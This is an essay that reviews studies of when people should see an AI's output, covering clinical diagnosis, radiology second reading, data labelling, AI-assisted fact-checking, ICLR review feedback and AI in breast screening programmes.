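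Neither order made physicians measurably better than the AI alone, so the trial gives no evidence that their judgement added to the model's accuracy on these cases. Their judgement would be more useful if the model made more mistakes. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, describes a trial in which 44 physicians could consult ChatGPT on six fictitious cases. For some of the physicians, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into ChatGPT's suggestions, and this group had significantly lower diagnostic scores than the others. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on using AI and were free to think through each case before consulting it. This trial didn't vary the order, but it shows that training and a free choice of when to consult the AI aren't enough to protect physicians from bad advice.

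### When the recommendation arrives too late

A commit step is designed for cases where the AI's answer is ready and the system holds it back, but in an emergency the AI has to wait for the same findings as the doctors. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* with 35 clinicians trained in treating severe injuries, most of them surgeons or emergency physicians. Each clinician listened to reports on 12 simulated patients, averaging 91 seconds each, and had 30 seconds after each report to finish answering. The researchers analysed two decisions per patient: whether the patient needed a blood transfusion and whether they needed neurosurgery.

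The clinicians had no AI support for three patients. For another three, a display summarised the findings as they came in, and for the remaining six, it also gave a recommendation on each decision after the report ended. The researchers simulated the AI and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

Many clinicians didn't wait for the recommendation. In about half of all decisions, they chose an answer after learning the patient's first vital signs and what had happened before arrival, but before seeing any physical examination results. In 134 of the 408 decisions that came with a recommendation, they moved on to the next patient before it was due to appear.

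Other participants had answered but were still on the case when the recommendation appeared, so they had in effect chosen to commit first. They switched in 15 of 66 decisions (23%) when their answer was wrong and the recommendation right, and in two of 31 (6%) when the reverse was true. They followed good advice more often than bad, but still rejected most of the good advice.

In another 12 decisions, clinicians gave their first answer only after seeing a wrong recommendation, and they agreed with it in six. That is much worse than two in 31, as supporters of committing first would expect. But the clinicians chose when to answer, and those who waited were probably the least sure. With only 12 decisions, the comparison is at most suggestive.

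Mastrianni and colleagues found that clinicians' odds of making a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the summary and recommendations as with no AI. They interpret the recommendations as a form of cognitive forcing that made people check their first answers. But the recommendations can't explain the whole improvement, some of which was probably due to chance or easier cases. The two AI displays were identical until the report ended, yet answers that clinicians settled on before then were right 64% of the time in the condition with recommendations, compared with 55% with the summary alone and 56% without AI. The 64% is slightly too high because it leaves out people who later corrected themselves, but there were too few of them to account for the gap.

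After the experiment, 18 clinicians said they had considered the recommendations and 12 said they had ignored them. An emergency physician said that even a wrong recommendation was useful if it made them stop and think. A senior surgeon found it "discomfiting" to be contradicted, and a surgical trainee expected that going against the AI would be harder in a real emergency.

Delaying a recommendation in such a setting can make it useless, because the team may have started preparing a transfusion by the time it appears. An earlier recommendation is less accurate because it is based on fewer findings. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that the AI could also show the team how likely a pending test is to change the recommendation and how long the result will take, so they can decide whether to wait.

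### Anchoring under time pressure

Time pressure may make people more likely to stick with whichever answer came first. Rastogi and colleagues found that people who saw the AI's prediction with the case were more likely to depart from a wrong prediction when they had more time. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which lay people answered before seeing the AI's recommendation, and extra time made them more likely to give up their own answer and accept the AI's. If both results hold for clinicians, time pressure makes them anchor more on the AI's answer when they see it with the case, and more on their own when they have to commit to one first.

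In *Stuck on Suggestions*, published in March 2026, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, they estimated it again for the same images, this time with an AI's estimate on screen. In each round, they had a 10-second limit per image for half of the images. The second round displayed the AI's estimate concurrently, so the study can't show whether committing to an estimate before seeing the AI's would have helped.

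With the AI's help, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with it. One type of DNA test requires an estimate of at least 25%. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the expert crossed this threshold to the AI's side, which put 29 estimates on the correct side and 38 on the wrong side. A tool can therefore make estimates more accurate on average and still cause errors at the threshold for a clinical decision.

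*Stuck on Suggestions* reports those 38 errors as an automation bias rate of 7%, which is hard to interpret. It is a share of all the estimates, including those where the AI was right, so the rate was higher among correct judgements that were followed by wrong advice. But some of the 38 errors would probably have happened without any AI, because pathologists' estimates of tumour cells vary a lot. Someone who said 23% in the first round might say 27% two weeks later. The study had no group that made both estimates unaided, which would have shown how often this happens.

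The same problem affects its measure of anchoring. The study calculated the weight of advice from absolute distances, so random changes in either direction count as movement towards the AI. In its regression, the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence on the final answer as the expert's own earlier estimate (coefficients of 0.44 and 0.55). But an expert who looked at the same tissue again without the AI would also tend to give an estimate close to that of a reasonably accurate AI, because both estimates depend on how many tumour cells are there. Recording the first judgement immediately before the reveal would avoid most of this uncertainty, since the expert would have little reason other than the AI's estimate to change an answer within seconds.

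Time pressure didn't change the number of errors the study counted as automation bias. There were 19 in 280 estimates both with and without the countdown. But those errors were larger under time pressure, averaging 28 points instead of 19 points, and the average weight given to the AI rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017). Part of that increase may be sensible, since a rushed expert has seen less of the tissue. Experts with more experience or more confidence in their unaided estimates gave the AI less weight.

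### Second readers and concurrent readers in radiology

Radiologists have been comparing readings with and without software for decades. *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians' Performance* (Li, Pehrson and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 38 such studies of chest X-rays and CT scans. In 20, the software was a second reader, and physicians did the unaided and aided readings in one sitting. In 19, it was a concurrent reader, and physicians came back for the aided reading after a break. One study used both designs.

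Averaged over the studies, AI raised sensitivity from 67.8% to 74.6% and specificity from 82.2% to 85.4%. This is good evidence that the software helped, but it doesn't show when readers should see the output, because nearly all the studies compared AI with no AI. Comparing the average gain in the 20 second-reader studies with that in the 19 concurrent studies wouldn't settle which timing is better, because the two groups used different scans, software and readers.

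A typical second-reader study compares readers' performance before and after they see the software's marks, which can't show whether reading unaided first helps. De Boo, van Hoorn and colleagues (2012), in *Observer training for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiography*, had six readers score each of 140 chest X-rays, 56 of which showed a lung nodule, first without the software and then with it. Suppose readers in such a study find 70% of nodules unaided and 76% after seeing the marks. Those figures don't show how many they would have found with the marks on screen from the start. If they would have found 78%, reading unaided first lowered the detection rate by two percentage points, and if they would have found 73%, it raised the rate by three.

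The software might not have caused the six-point gain. Readers who look at a scan again may notice something they missed, even without the software's marks. Readers who know that help is coming may also search less carefully the first time, which lowers the "before" score and makes the software look better. The trial by Everett and colleagues has the same weakness in its comparison of physicians with and without AI. The 75% for ordinary resources came from physicians' first answers, which the same physicians then revised, so their rise to 82% includes whatever they gained from thinking about the case again.

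Li and colleagues' review includes one direct comparison, by Beyer and colleagues, of concurrent reading and second reading with software that finds lung nodules on CT scans. Li and colleagues report that concurrent reading raised sensitivity from 56.6% to 61.6% and took 43 seconds longer than unaided reading, while second reading lowered sensitivity from 56.5% to 52.9% and shortened reading time from 294 to 274 seconds. They have probably swapped the two results, because second reading adds another look after a complete unaided reading and so can hardly shorten the total time.

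If the labels are swapped, the study supports committing first. With second reading, radiologists found five percentage points more of the nodules and took about 15% more time. They were slightly faster with concurrent reading but missed more nodules than with no software. They may have concentrated on the places the software marked and searched the rest of the scan less thoroughly, which is the kind of saving in effort that Chen and colleagues' model describes.

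Other comparisons show a smaller difference in accuracy. Gleeson and colleagues cite several studies in which concurrent reading was faster than second reading and performance was only minimally poorer. They describe the evidence as limited and the results as varied, and note that the studies often covered only one task, such as finding nodules. In practice, a radiologist must also check the whole scan for other problems, so the time saved on nodules may be a small part of the total reading time.

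Time is the main reason radiologists dislike using software as a second reader. According to Gleeson and colleagues, experienced radiologists already find an acceptable share of nodules and regard sorting through the software's false marks as a "time-thief". Reported reading times can be ambiguous, however, because "with AI" can mean the whole reading or only the second look. In *Computer-aided detection of brain metastasis on 3D MR imaging*, a 2017 study of four readers, the average reading time was 114 seconds without the software and 72 seconds with it. The software saved more than a third of the time if the 72 seconds covered a complete reading, but it raised the total to 186 seconds if they came after an unaided reading.

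Concurrent help doesn't always reduce sensitivity. *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers*, part of a British lung cancer screening trial, tested help from people instead of software. Radiographers, who take the scans, marked possible nodules on each scan before a radiologist read it. Most of the radiologists found more nodules and read faster, but they also reported more false positives. The study couldn't determine whether a radiologist would have reported the same false positive without the radiographer's mark.

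Li and colleagues describe studies in which readers were more willing to add a finding the software had marked than to withdraw one it hadn't marked. The radiologists at Mars did the same. Software used as a second reader is therefore likely to correct more missed findings than false alarms, and a clinic whose main problem is false alarms may gain little from it.

The benefit also depends on who is reading. In the brain metastasis study, the two readers who had missed most on their own raised their sensitivity from 69% to 77% and from 66% to 75%, while the two better readers gained less than two percentage points each. Li and colleagues found several studies in which less experienced physicians benefited most, but also a few in which more experienced physicians did. One explanation for the exceptions is that beginners make more false reports and are slow to withdraw them even when the software's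 output contradicts them.

To isolate the effect of deciding first, researchers would have to randomly assign radiologists to second or concurrent reading of the same scans with the same software, and time each reading from start to finish. A third group that read every scan twice without software would show how much of the gain comes from looking again.

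## Studies of people who label data or check AI output

Developers pay people to label data, for example by marking whether a comment is abusive or a sentence is true, and use the labels to train and test AI systems. A language model now often suggests the label, and a person checks it. Copying an AI's mistake can have wider effects in this work than in a single radiology diagnosis, because the wrong label goes into the data. Models later trained on that data can learn the same error, and the current model can look more accurate than it is when tested against it.

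Suppose a model labels 1,000 sentences as true or false and gets 800 right. If raters label the same sentences without seeing the model's labels and get them all right, the developer measures the model's accuracy as 80%. If the raters instead see the model's labels first and adopt 40% of the 200 wrong ones, the answer key contains 80 of the model's mistakes. The model then matches the key on 880 sentences, so its measured accuracy rises to 88%. In general, if a model's true accuracy is a and raters adopt a share k of its wrong labels, its measured accuracy is a + (1 − a)k.

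The same key would lower a better model's score. Suppose another model gets 850 sentences right and its errors are unrelated to the first model's. It gets about 68 of the 80 spoiled sentences right, but these count as errors. On the other 12 it makes the same mistake as the first model, which counts as correct. Its score is 850 − 68 + 12 = 794, or 79.4%, so the developer would choose the worse model.

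### Suggested labels on subjective tasks

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (*Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, 2025) measured how readily people adopt a model's labels when a task has several plausible answers. Their 410 crowdworkers read quotes from community conversations, mainly about health and vaccines in New York during the Covid-19 pandemic, and marked the themes in each. The New York list had 20 themes, such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people labelled each of 200 quotes, and a theme counted as present if at least three chose it.

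One group saw no suggestions, and three others saw labels from a November 2023 version of GPT-4. The labels appeared as text below the quote for one group, as text with a note that it came from AI for another, and as answers already highlighted in the form for the third. To measure the effect on testing, Schroeder and colleagues calculated GPT-4's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the labels in the answer key and adds few others.

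| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that the majority also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's average F1 score against the majority's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 (plain text) |
| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

The suggestions didn't save time, although the workers who saw them also had to answer an extra question about how helpful they were. These workers felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but did no better on questions that checked their understanding. The majority found the theme "basing decisions on data" in four quotes without suggestions and in 19 with plain-text suggestions, so a researcher studying why people got vaccinated could draw different conclusions from the two sets of results.

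This doesn't prove that the labels got worse, because someone with 20 themes to remember will overlook some, and a suggestion can be a useful reminder. Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026), in *WhoSaidIt*, rechecked labels that people had applied in routine work at the language-learning company Duolingo. The labels were nearly always right, but for most categories the annotators had missed many cases, often about half. Texts on which a model had disagreed with the annotators were overrepresented in the sample, so the true share of missed cases is probably lower.

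Even if some of the changes were corrections, GPT-4's higher score isn't evidence that it labels well, because it influenced the labels it was scored against. Checking it against another language model wouldn't solve this. Schroeder and colleagues found that the open model Llama 3.1 scored 0.62 against GPT-4's labels but 0.44 against the unaided majority's labels. The two models seem to interpret the themes similarly to each other and differently from people.

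*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) offers more evidence that agreement can rise for good and bad reasons. Judges from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology decided whether a cited passage gave a sentence full, partial or no support. They matched GPT-4o's label 56% of the time on 22 topics where they worked without seeing it, and 72% of the time on 14 other topics where they could see it. Because the topics differed, seeing the label may not explain the whole increase.

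The most serious disagreements, in which GPT-4o's label was full support and the judge's was none, stayed at about 6% of cases. The judges apparently still overruled obvious errors and accepted GPT-4o's label mostly in borderline cases. Another person then reassessed 537 of the disagreements from scratch, and sided with GPT-4o about half the time and with the original judge about a third of the time. Some judges who adopted GPT-4o's label were therefore probably correcting their own mistakes. But rechecking only the disagreements can't reveal errors that judges copied from GPT-4o, because in those cases the two labels match.

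Suggestions do save time on other tasks. *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts extracting details of events from news stories adopted 60% of the AI's answers and worked 25% faster. *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (Mikulová, Straka and colleagues, 2023) found that annotators marking up grammar worked faster and more consistently when they corrected an accurate program's output, with no loss of quality. Wrong suggestions are easier to spot in grammar than in vaccine attitudes because grammar has firmer rules.

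In the 2025 paper *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, two annotators judged the emotions in short texts, first with a model's labels on screen and then without them. Hiding the labels lowered agreement only slightly and made the work take about 50% longer, so the researchers went back to showing them. But two people are too few to establish that the labels had little influence.

### Which kind of help misleads fact-checkers

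As AI systems do harder work, the people who check that work will need help from AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, in which case the human check would add nothing.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at the same company tested which kinds of help have this effect. Crowdworkers judged the accuracy of sentences that Google's Gemini had written in late 2023 and early 2024. An AI fact-checker searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, while individual unaided raters averaged 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority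 vote of unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues concentrated on these 280 sentences because it makes sense to send people the ones on which they beat the AI.

The study compared ten groups of raters, averaging 72 raters each. One group worked unaided, and the other nine saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. The table shows individual raters' accuracy for three of the groups.

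| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% (calculated from the rest of the row) |

Showing people the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped most when the AI was right and hurt most when it was wrong. A verdict with a confidence score but no evidence also led to overreliance. A verdict alone lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong, but the drop could be due to chance. Only the quoted evidence, shown with the search results, helped when the AI was right without hurting when it was wrong. Paying a bonus for accuracy didn't reduce overreliance.

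In Jain and colleagues' study, one group of raters saw two AI outputs arguing for opposite verdicts. They didn't overrely on the AI, but they were no more accurate than unaided raters. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a method for labelling historical documents, also shows people two conflicting outputs to limit anchoring. Jain and colleagues' result suggests that this could stop people from deferring to the AI without making their labels more accurate, although the raters in that study had an unusually large amount of text to read.

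Accuracy over the whole set was 91.3% when the majority vote of evidence-aided raters decided the low-confidence sentences and the AI decided the rest. With unaided raters, it was 89.3%. Part of the gain may be due to practice, because some of the aided raters had taken part in earlier rounds. In a later round with more practised raters, the evidence no longer helped significantly, and adding the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence made raters less accurate than those working alone.

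All the aided groups saw the AI's output above the sentence from the start, so the experiment shows what to display but not when. A designer could combine the two ideas by showing the AI's evidence first, asking for a judgement and then revealing the AI's verdict. This would follow the forensic rule of leaving conclusions until late. The AI would still influence the first judgement, because it chose which evidence to quote and may have missed a source that contradicts its verdict.

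### AI feedback on finished reviews

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest experiment in which people finished their own assessment before hearing from an AI. It took place at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major AI conference where reviewers comment on each submitted paper and score it. The researchers randomly selected about half of the 44,831 reviews for feedback from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About an hour after a reviewer submitted one of these reviews, the system posted private comments, which the reviewer could ignore.

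The AI commented on the review without seeing the reviewer's scores, and it gave no verdict of its own on the paper. It asked reviewers to make vague criticisms specific, pointed to passages that might answer their questions, and flagged unprofessional remarks.

Reviewers made more than trivial edits to 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of reviews in the control group. Some reviews selected for feedback received none, mostly because the AI found nothing to improve. Counting those as unchanged lowers the rate from 26.6% to 22.4%, still more than twice the control rate.

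Reviewers who revised after feedback added an average of 80 words. Two AI researchers compared old and new versions without knowing which was which, and preferred the new one in 89 of 100 cases. Thakkar and colleagues had picked those cases from reviews where the reviewer adopted most of the AI's suggestions, so a typical revision may have improved less. Authors also wrote 6% longer replies to reviewers selected for feedback.

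The feedback barely affected judgements of the papers. During the review period, 8.1% of reviewers with feedback changed at least one score, compared with 7.5% of the control group, and the average change in scores didn't differ significantly. The acceptance rate didn't differ significantly either, at 32.3% for papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% for papers with none.

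Many people will therefore reopen finished work if the AI asks them to explain themselves better. Improving an explanation is easier than admitting a mistake, so the result doesn't show how they would respond if the AI marked their score as wrong. It also doesn't show whether deciding before seeing the AI's feedback is better than deciding after, because the control group received no feedback.

### Labelling before the reveal

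Some labelling projects already make people record their own judgement before seeing the model's. At Duolingo, annotators label short texts by who might plausibly say them, such as a child or a vegetarian, so that the characters in its app say suitable things. In the process that Gao and colleagues describe, annotators label each text before anyone considers the model's answer. A senior expert then reviews some of the disagreements, and the annotator's label stands unless there is clear evidence against it. The model still has some indirect influence, because GPT-4o helped to draw up the labelling guidelines. *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (2026) describes a check in which two raters scored 30 examples without seeing the language model's scores.

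*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) accepts that labelling without AI help removes anchoring, but objects that it leaves experts without support. It proposes instead that experts decide what information an answer should contain, while the AI only checks whether that information is there. Commit-then-reveal also addresses the objection, because experts get AI support after giving their first label. But the developer then has two labels for each item and must decide which to keep.

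The best choice may depend on what the labels are for. Suppose the model from the first example, which is 80% accurate, works with raters who are 90% accurate and make unrelated errors. The raters' first labels match the model's on 740 of the 1,000 sentences. After seeing the model's labels, they switch in 60% of the disagreements where the model is right and 20% of those where it is wrong. These switches correct 48 labels and introduce 36 errors, raising the labels' accuracy from 90% to 91.2%. That makes them slightly better for training, but the model now matches 824 of them, although it labeled only 800 sentences correctly.

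The first labels understate the model's accuracy, because the raters' mistakes count against it. They still rank models fairly if those mistakes are unrelated to any model's. The 85% accurate rival scores higher than the original model on the first labels, 78% to 74%, but lower on the revised labels, about 79% to 82%. A developer who wants to compare models should therefore use the first labels, or have experts who haven't seen any model's output correct them.

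If annotators see the model's label after each item, their first labels on later items may not be independent of the model. *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019) reports that annotators who had worked with suggestions leaned towards the model's labels, and that in one of the two fields studied the bias persisted after the suggestions stopped. Green and Chen's participants also learned from the model's estimates on earlier cases. Collecting every first label before revealing any of the model's labels would prevent this influence.

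None of these studies compares labelling before and after seeing a model's suggestion, and a limited search found no labelling experiment that does. Researchers could run one by randomly assigning raters to four groups that label the same items:

- The first group labels without AI.
- The second sees the model's label with each item.
- The third labels first, then sees the model's label and may revise.
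- The fourth labels twice without AI, to show how much a second look helps by itself.

Experts who never see the model's output would provide the correct labels. The researchers could then count how many of the model's errors each group adopted and how many of its own errors it corrected, and time the whole process. They should also score at least two models against each group's labels, including one whose suggestions nobody saw, to test whether the order changes which model scores higher.

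## Deployed systems in breast screening

Breast screening has the longest and largest record of routine commit-then-reveal use. Screening programmes invite healthy women for a mammogram, an X-ray of each breast, and radiologists decide whom to recall for further tests. Since 1998, US regulators have approved programs that mark suspicious areas after the radiologist has finished reading the mammogram. Some newer AI systems also show alerts only after a human has made a decision.

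Few of the women screened have cancer, so a small change in how readily radiologists recall women for more tests affects many healthy women. In a recent German study, radiologists working without AI recalled 38.3 of every 1,000 women and found cancer in 5.7, so about 85% of the women they recalled were healthy. A program that makes radiologists recall more women may help them find more cancers, but it will also send more healthy women for extra imaging and sometimes a biopsy.

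### What the approvals required

The first such program was the ImageChecker M1000, made by R2 Technology in California. According to the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* (1998), it was meant to draw the radiologist's attention to marked areas after the initial reading, so that she would overlook less.

According to an FDA press paper (1998), the radiologist first reviews the films in the usual way and then switches on ImageChecker. She looks at the highlighted areas on a monitor and rechecks them on the original film for anything she missed. This order was easy to keep because the film and the marks were on separate displays. On a digital workstation, the marks may be one click away as soon as the image opens.

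The order suited the kind of error the program was meant to catch. The FDA estimated that for every 80 cancers radiologists found in routine screening, they missed another 20. In about half of the missed cases, they had overlooked visible signs of cancer, and in the rest the visible signs had looked benign. A mark can draw a radiologist's attention to a spot she overlooked, but it helps less with a spot she has already examined and judged harmless.

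In the manufacturer's studies of more than 40,000 mammograms, ImageChecker raised detection from about 80 cancers in 100 to almost 88. If the whole gain came from the ten or so overlooked cancers, the program must have marked most of them and the radiologists must have acted on nearly every correct mark. These radiologists would then have been far more responsive than the veterinary radiologists at Mars, who added only about one in ten of the flagged findings they had initially left out.

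The approval statement requires a completed reading but doesn't mention recording it, so a clinic could comply fully and have no first judgement on file.

For almost two decades, the FDA kept to this order. The approvals of MammoReader (FDA, 2002) and Second Look (FDA, 2002) repeat the ImageChecker wording. Two later summaries, which Innolitics republished as *M-VU ALGORITHM ENGINE* and *PARASCRIPT ACCUDETECT 6.1.0*, describe programs approved in 2012 and 2013 for review "after completing an initial read".

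In March 2017, the FDA made the first exception when it approved a program from iCAD for concurrent use with tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that produces a stack of image slices through the breast. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2017) notes that no other concurrent program existed for either tomosynthesis or ordinary mammograms. Before this approval, any US radiologist who consulted detection software while first reading a mammogram was departing from its approved use.

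The software's goal changed along with the reading order. ImageChecker's case for approval was that radiologists found more cancers with it, while iCAD had to show that radiologists were faster with its program and not appreciably less accurate. In iCAD's study, 20 radiologists read 240 cases with and without the software, at least four weeks apart.

The iCAD program also illustrates the risk of concurrent display. It highlights up to five areas in each image stack but doesn't detect calcifications, the small calcium deposits that are sometimes the only sign of a cancer. In the company's tests, it picked up 44 of 48 cancers that showed as soft-tissue changes, but only 44 of 61 when the sample also included cancers visible only as calcifications. The FDA therefore warns radiologists to review the whole set of images. A radiologist who starts with the highlighted areas has to remember to do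 this full review, which an unaided first reading would already have included.

Manufacturers can win FDA approval for software that shows its output after the radiologist's initial reading without testing whether this works better than showing it earlier. The FDA lists the timing of the output among the factors that may affect performance, but says the most relevant comparison is generally with radiologists reading unaided. For second-reader software, it also accepts a comparison with two clinicians reading the same images.

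### Why the early software disappointed

Results from ordinary clinics fell short of the 1998 claims. Fenton and colleagues (2007) and Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared US screening with and without the software, and neither found a clear gain in cancer detection. But in CADET II, a British trial published in 2008, one radiologist with the software found about as many cancers as two radiologists without it.

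None of these studies compared second reading with concurrent reading, so they can't show whether the reading order caused their results. CADET II also doesn't isolate the software's effect, because its comparison group had a second human reader instead. The two US studies compared reading with and without software, in clinics where nobody controlled when radiologists opened the software's marks. Their results have three plausible explanations, which are hard to separate.

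One possible explanation is that the software was poor, and in particular that it marked too many harmless spots. Suppose 7 in 1,000 women screened have cancer and, as the FDA estimated, radiologists overlook visible signs in a tenth of those cases. They would then overlook visible signs of cancer in about one in 1,400 women screened. If the program puts one false mark on every second mammogram, a radiologist must dismiss about 700 false marks for each overlooked cancer it could help her find. Since nearly all the marks would be false, she would soon expect every mark to be false.

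Reading the mammogram before seeing the AI's marks may have made this worse, if radiologists were as reluctant to reopen a finished reading as those at Mars. But that order can't easily explain a rise in false alarms, because a radiologist attached to her first answer would ignore wrong marks as well as correct ones.

The third explanation is that radiologists opened the software's marks before finishing their own reading, which turns second reading into concurrent reading. The FDA's proposal to regulate the software less strictly, published in the Federal Register (2018), lists failure to follow the reading protocol as a form of misuse that may lower sensitivity. In a laboratory study by Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, concurrent AI lowered radiologists' sensitivity from 81% to 75% and raised their specificity from 67% to 86%.

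The FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) requires manufacturers to describe the intended reading protocol and the training users need in the product's labelling. One commenter asked the FDA to require data collection after the software went on sale as well, and periodic retraining so that clinicians would know which protocol to follow. The FDA declined both requests, citing nearly 20 years of experience without required follow-up studies and no reports of harm or malfunction in the previous ten years.

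That record is weak evidence of whether radiologists finished their own reading before switching on the marks. A clinic might report a program that crashes, but nobody is likely to report a colleague for switching on the marks too soon. If she then misses a cancer outside the marked areas, it will look like any other missed cancer. The order would have been easy to check if the software had logged when each radiologist finished her reading and when she opened the marks.

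Several recent screening systems that show their output after a human decision have found additional cancers. This is indirect evidence that the early software's poor results were more likely due to its quality than to the timing of its output, although radiologists' departures from the protocol could also have contributed.

### Alerts after a normal reading

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) describes PRAIM, the largest recent study. PRAIM covered 463,094 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. In Germany, two radiologists read each mammogram, a practice called double reading. PRAIM's 119 radiologists could choose whether to use the AI system, and they used it for 260,739 of the women.

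The system includes a safety net, which alerts a radiologist to look again if she calls a mammogram normal and the AI rates it as highly suspicious. This is a one-sided form of conditional reveal, because only a reading of "normal" can lead to an alert. The radiologist sees far fewer alerts than she would with a program that marked every doubtful spot, and each alert concerns a decision she has just made.

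| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 38.3 | 37.4 |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 14.9% | 17.9% |
| Biopsies that found cancer | 59.2% | 64.5% |

Radiologists using the AI found 17.6% more cancers (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). That is one extra cancer per 1,000 women, or about 260 among 260,739 women. The recall rate was slightly lower with AI, but the difference could be due to chance.

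The safety net alone can't explain these figures. An alert can turn a normal reading into a recall but can't cancel a recall. If alerts had produced all the extra cancers, they would have added at least one recall per 1,000 women. But the recall rate was 0.9 per 1,000 lower in the AI group, so recalls for other reasons would have to have been at least 1.9 per 1,000 lower. Some other feature of the AI support may have made radiologists less inclined to recall healthy women, or the two groups of women may have differed.

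The two groups could have differed because the radiologists decided when to use the AI. If they tended to turn it on for mammograms that already looked worrying, the AI group would contain more cancers even if the AI made no difference. That should also have raised the recall rate, but the rate didn't rise, so a strong bias seems unlikely. A weaker one could still explain part of the gain.

PRAIM is good evidence that radiologists can use this package of AI support in ordinary screening without recalling more women. It doesn't compare showing alerts after a reading with showing the same information from the start. The overall rates also don't show how much the safety net contributed. Measuring that requires separate counts of the alerts, the alerts radiologists accepted, and the recalls and cancer diagnoses that followed.

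Even a count of cancers found after radiologists accepted an alert could exaggerate the safety net's benefit, because radiologists who expect an alert to catch their oversights may search less carefully. Researchers can check for this by comparing first judgements made with the safety net switched on against readings of similar mammograms made without it. If radiologists miss more cancers when it is on, some of the cancers credited to the safety net are ones they would have found without it.

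AI-STREAM, a South Korean study published in 2025, comes closer to a full commit-then-reveal workflow. Radiologists recorded a reading before seeing the AI's output and another afterwards. They found more cancers on the second reading without a significant rise in recalls. Both readings covered the same women, so differences between patients with and without AI-assisted readings can't explain the result, though they might in PRAIM.

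However, as in older second-reader studies, some of the gain could come from a second look or a less careful first reading. AI-STREAM supports the claim that radiologists will revise a recorded judgement when good software contradicts it, but it does not show whether they would have found as many cancers, or more, with the AI's output on screen from the beginning.

### An extra review after two radiologists

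*Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which AI acts as an additional reader after double reading is complete. Two radiologists first read the mammogram and reach a decision as usual. The AI then flags some cases for arbitration, in which other clinicians review the images and decide whether to recall the woman. The researchers followed the system through a pilot at one centre, a wider pilot at several centres, and a full rollout.

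The process found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 cases than double reading alone. For scale, the radiologists without AI in PRAIM found 5.7 cancers per 1,000, although the two studies screened different populations. Some of the researchers worked for Kheiron Medical Technologies, which makes the AI, so independent replication would be valuable.

This design makes the benefit unusually easy to measure because the ordinary decision is recorded before the AI can affect it. Each additional cancer is therefore one that the usual process would have missed. Neither radiologist sees the AI's output while reading, so they can't anchor on it. But the comparison is with no extra review, and a third radiologist who reread a similar number of difficult cases might also have found some of these cancers.

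Because the AI can only add cases for review, this process can't reduce false alarms from the original two readers. Its effectiveness also depends on how seriously reviewers take cases that only the AI flagged. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists, reviewers apparently gave less weight to AI flags than to radiologists' flags. Reviewers could therefore dismiss a cancer that the AI had found.

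### When the second reader sees the first reader's marks

A laboratory study of double reading instead showed the second reader the first reader's opinion from the start. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, gave four radiologists in France mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Boxes on the images showed where a first reader had seen something suspicious. The second reader could accept or dismiss each box or add new marks, and made the final decision.

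For each second reader, the researchers randomly assigned half of the cases to have marks from an AI and half to have marks from one of five other radiologists. They also randomly decided whether to reveal the source. All the marks were boxes in the same style, so a second reader who wasn't told the source couldn't identify it from their appearance. The study produced 1,760 second readings, counting each breast separately.

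| Source of the first marks | Measure | First reader alone | After the second reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Sensitivity | 83.6% | 85.2% |
| AI | Specificity | 71.5% | 79.5% |
| Radiologist | Sensitivity | 84.3% | 90.7% |
| Radiologist | Specificity | 84.5% | 83.6% |

The AI found about as many cancers as the radiologists but gave many more false alarms. The second readers removed some of those false alarms, but the final decisions were still less accurate when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a radiologist did (85.0%). When a radiologist read first, the second readers helped mostly by finding cancers that the first reader had missed.

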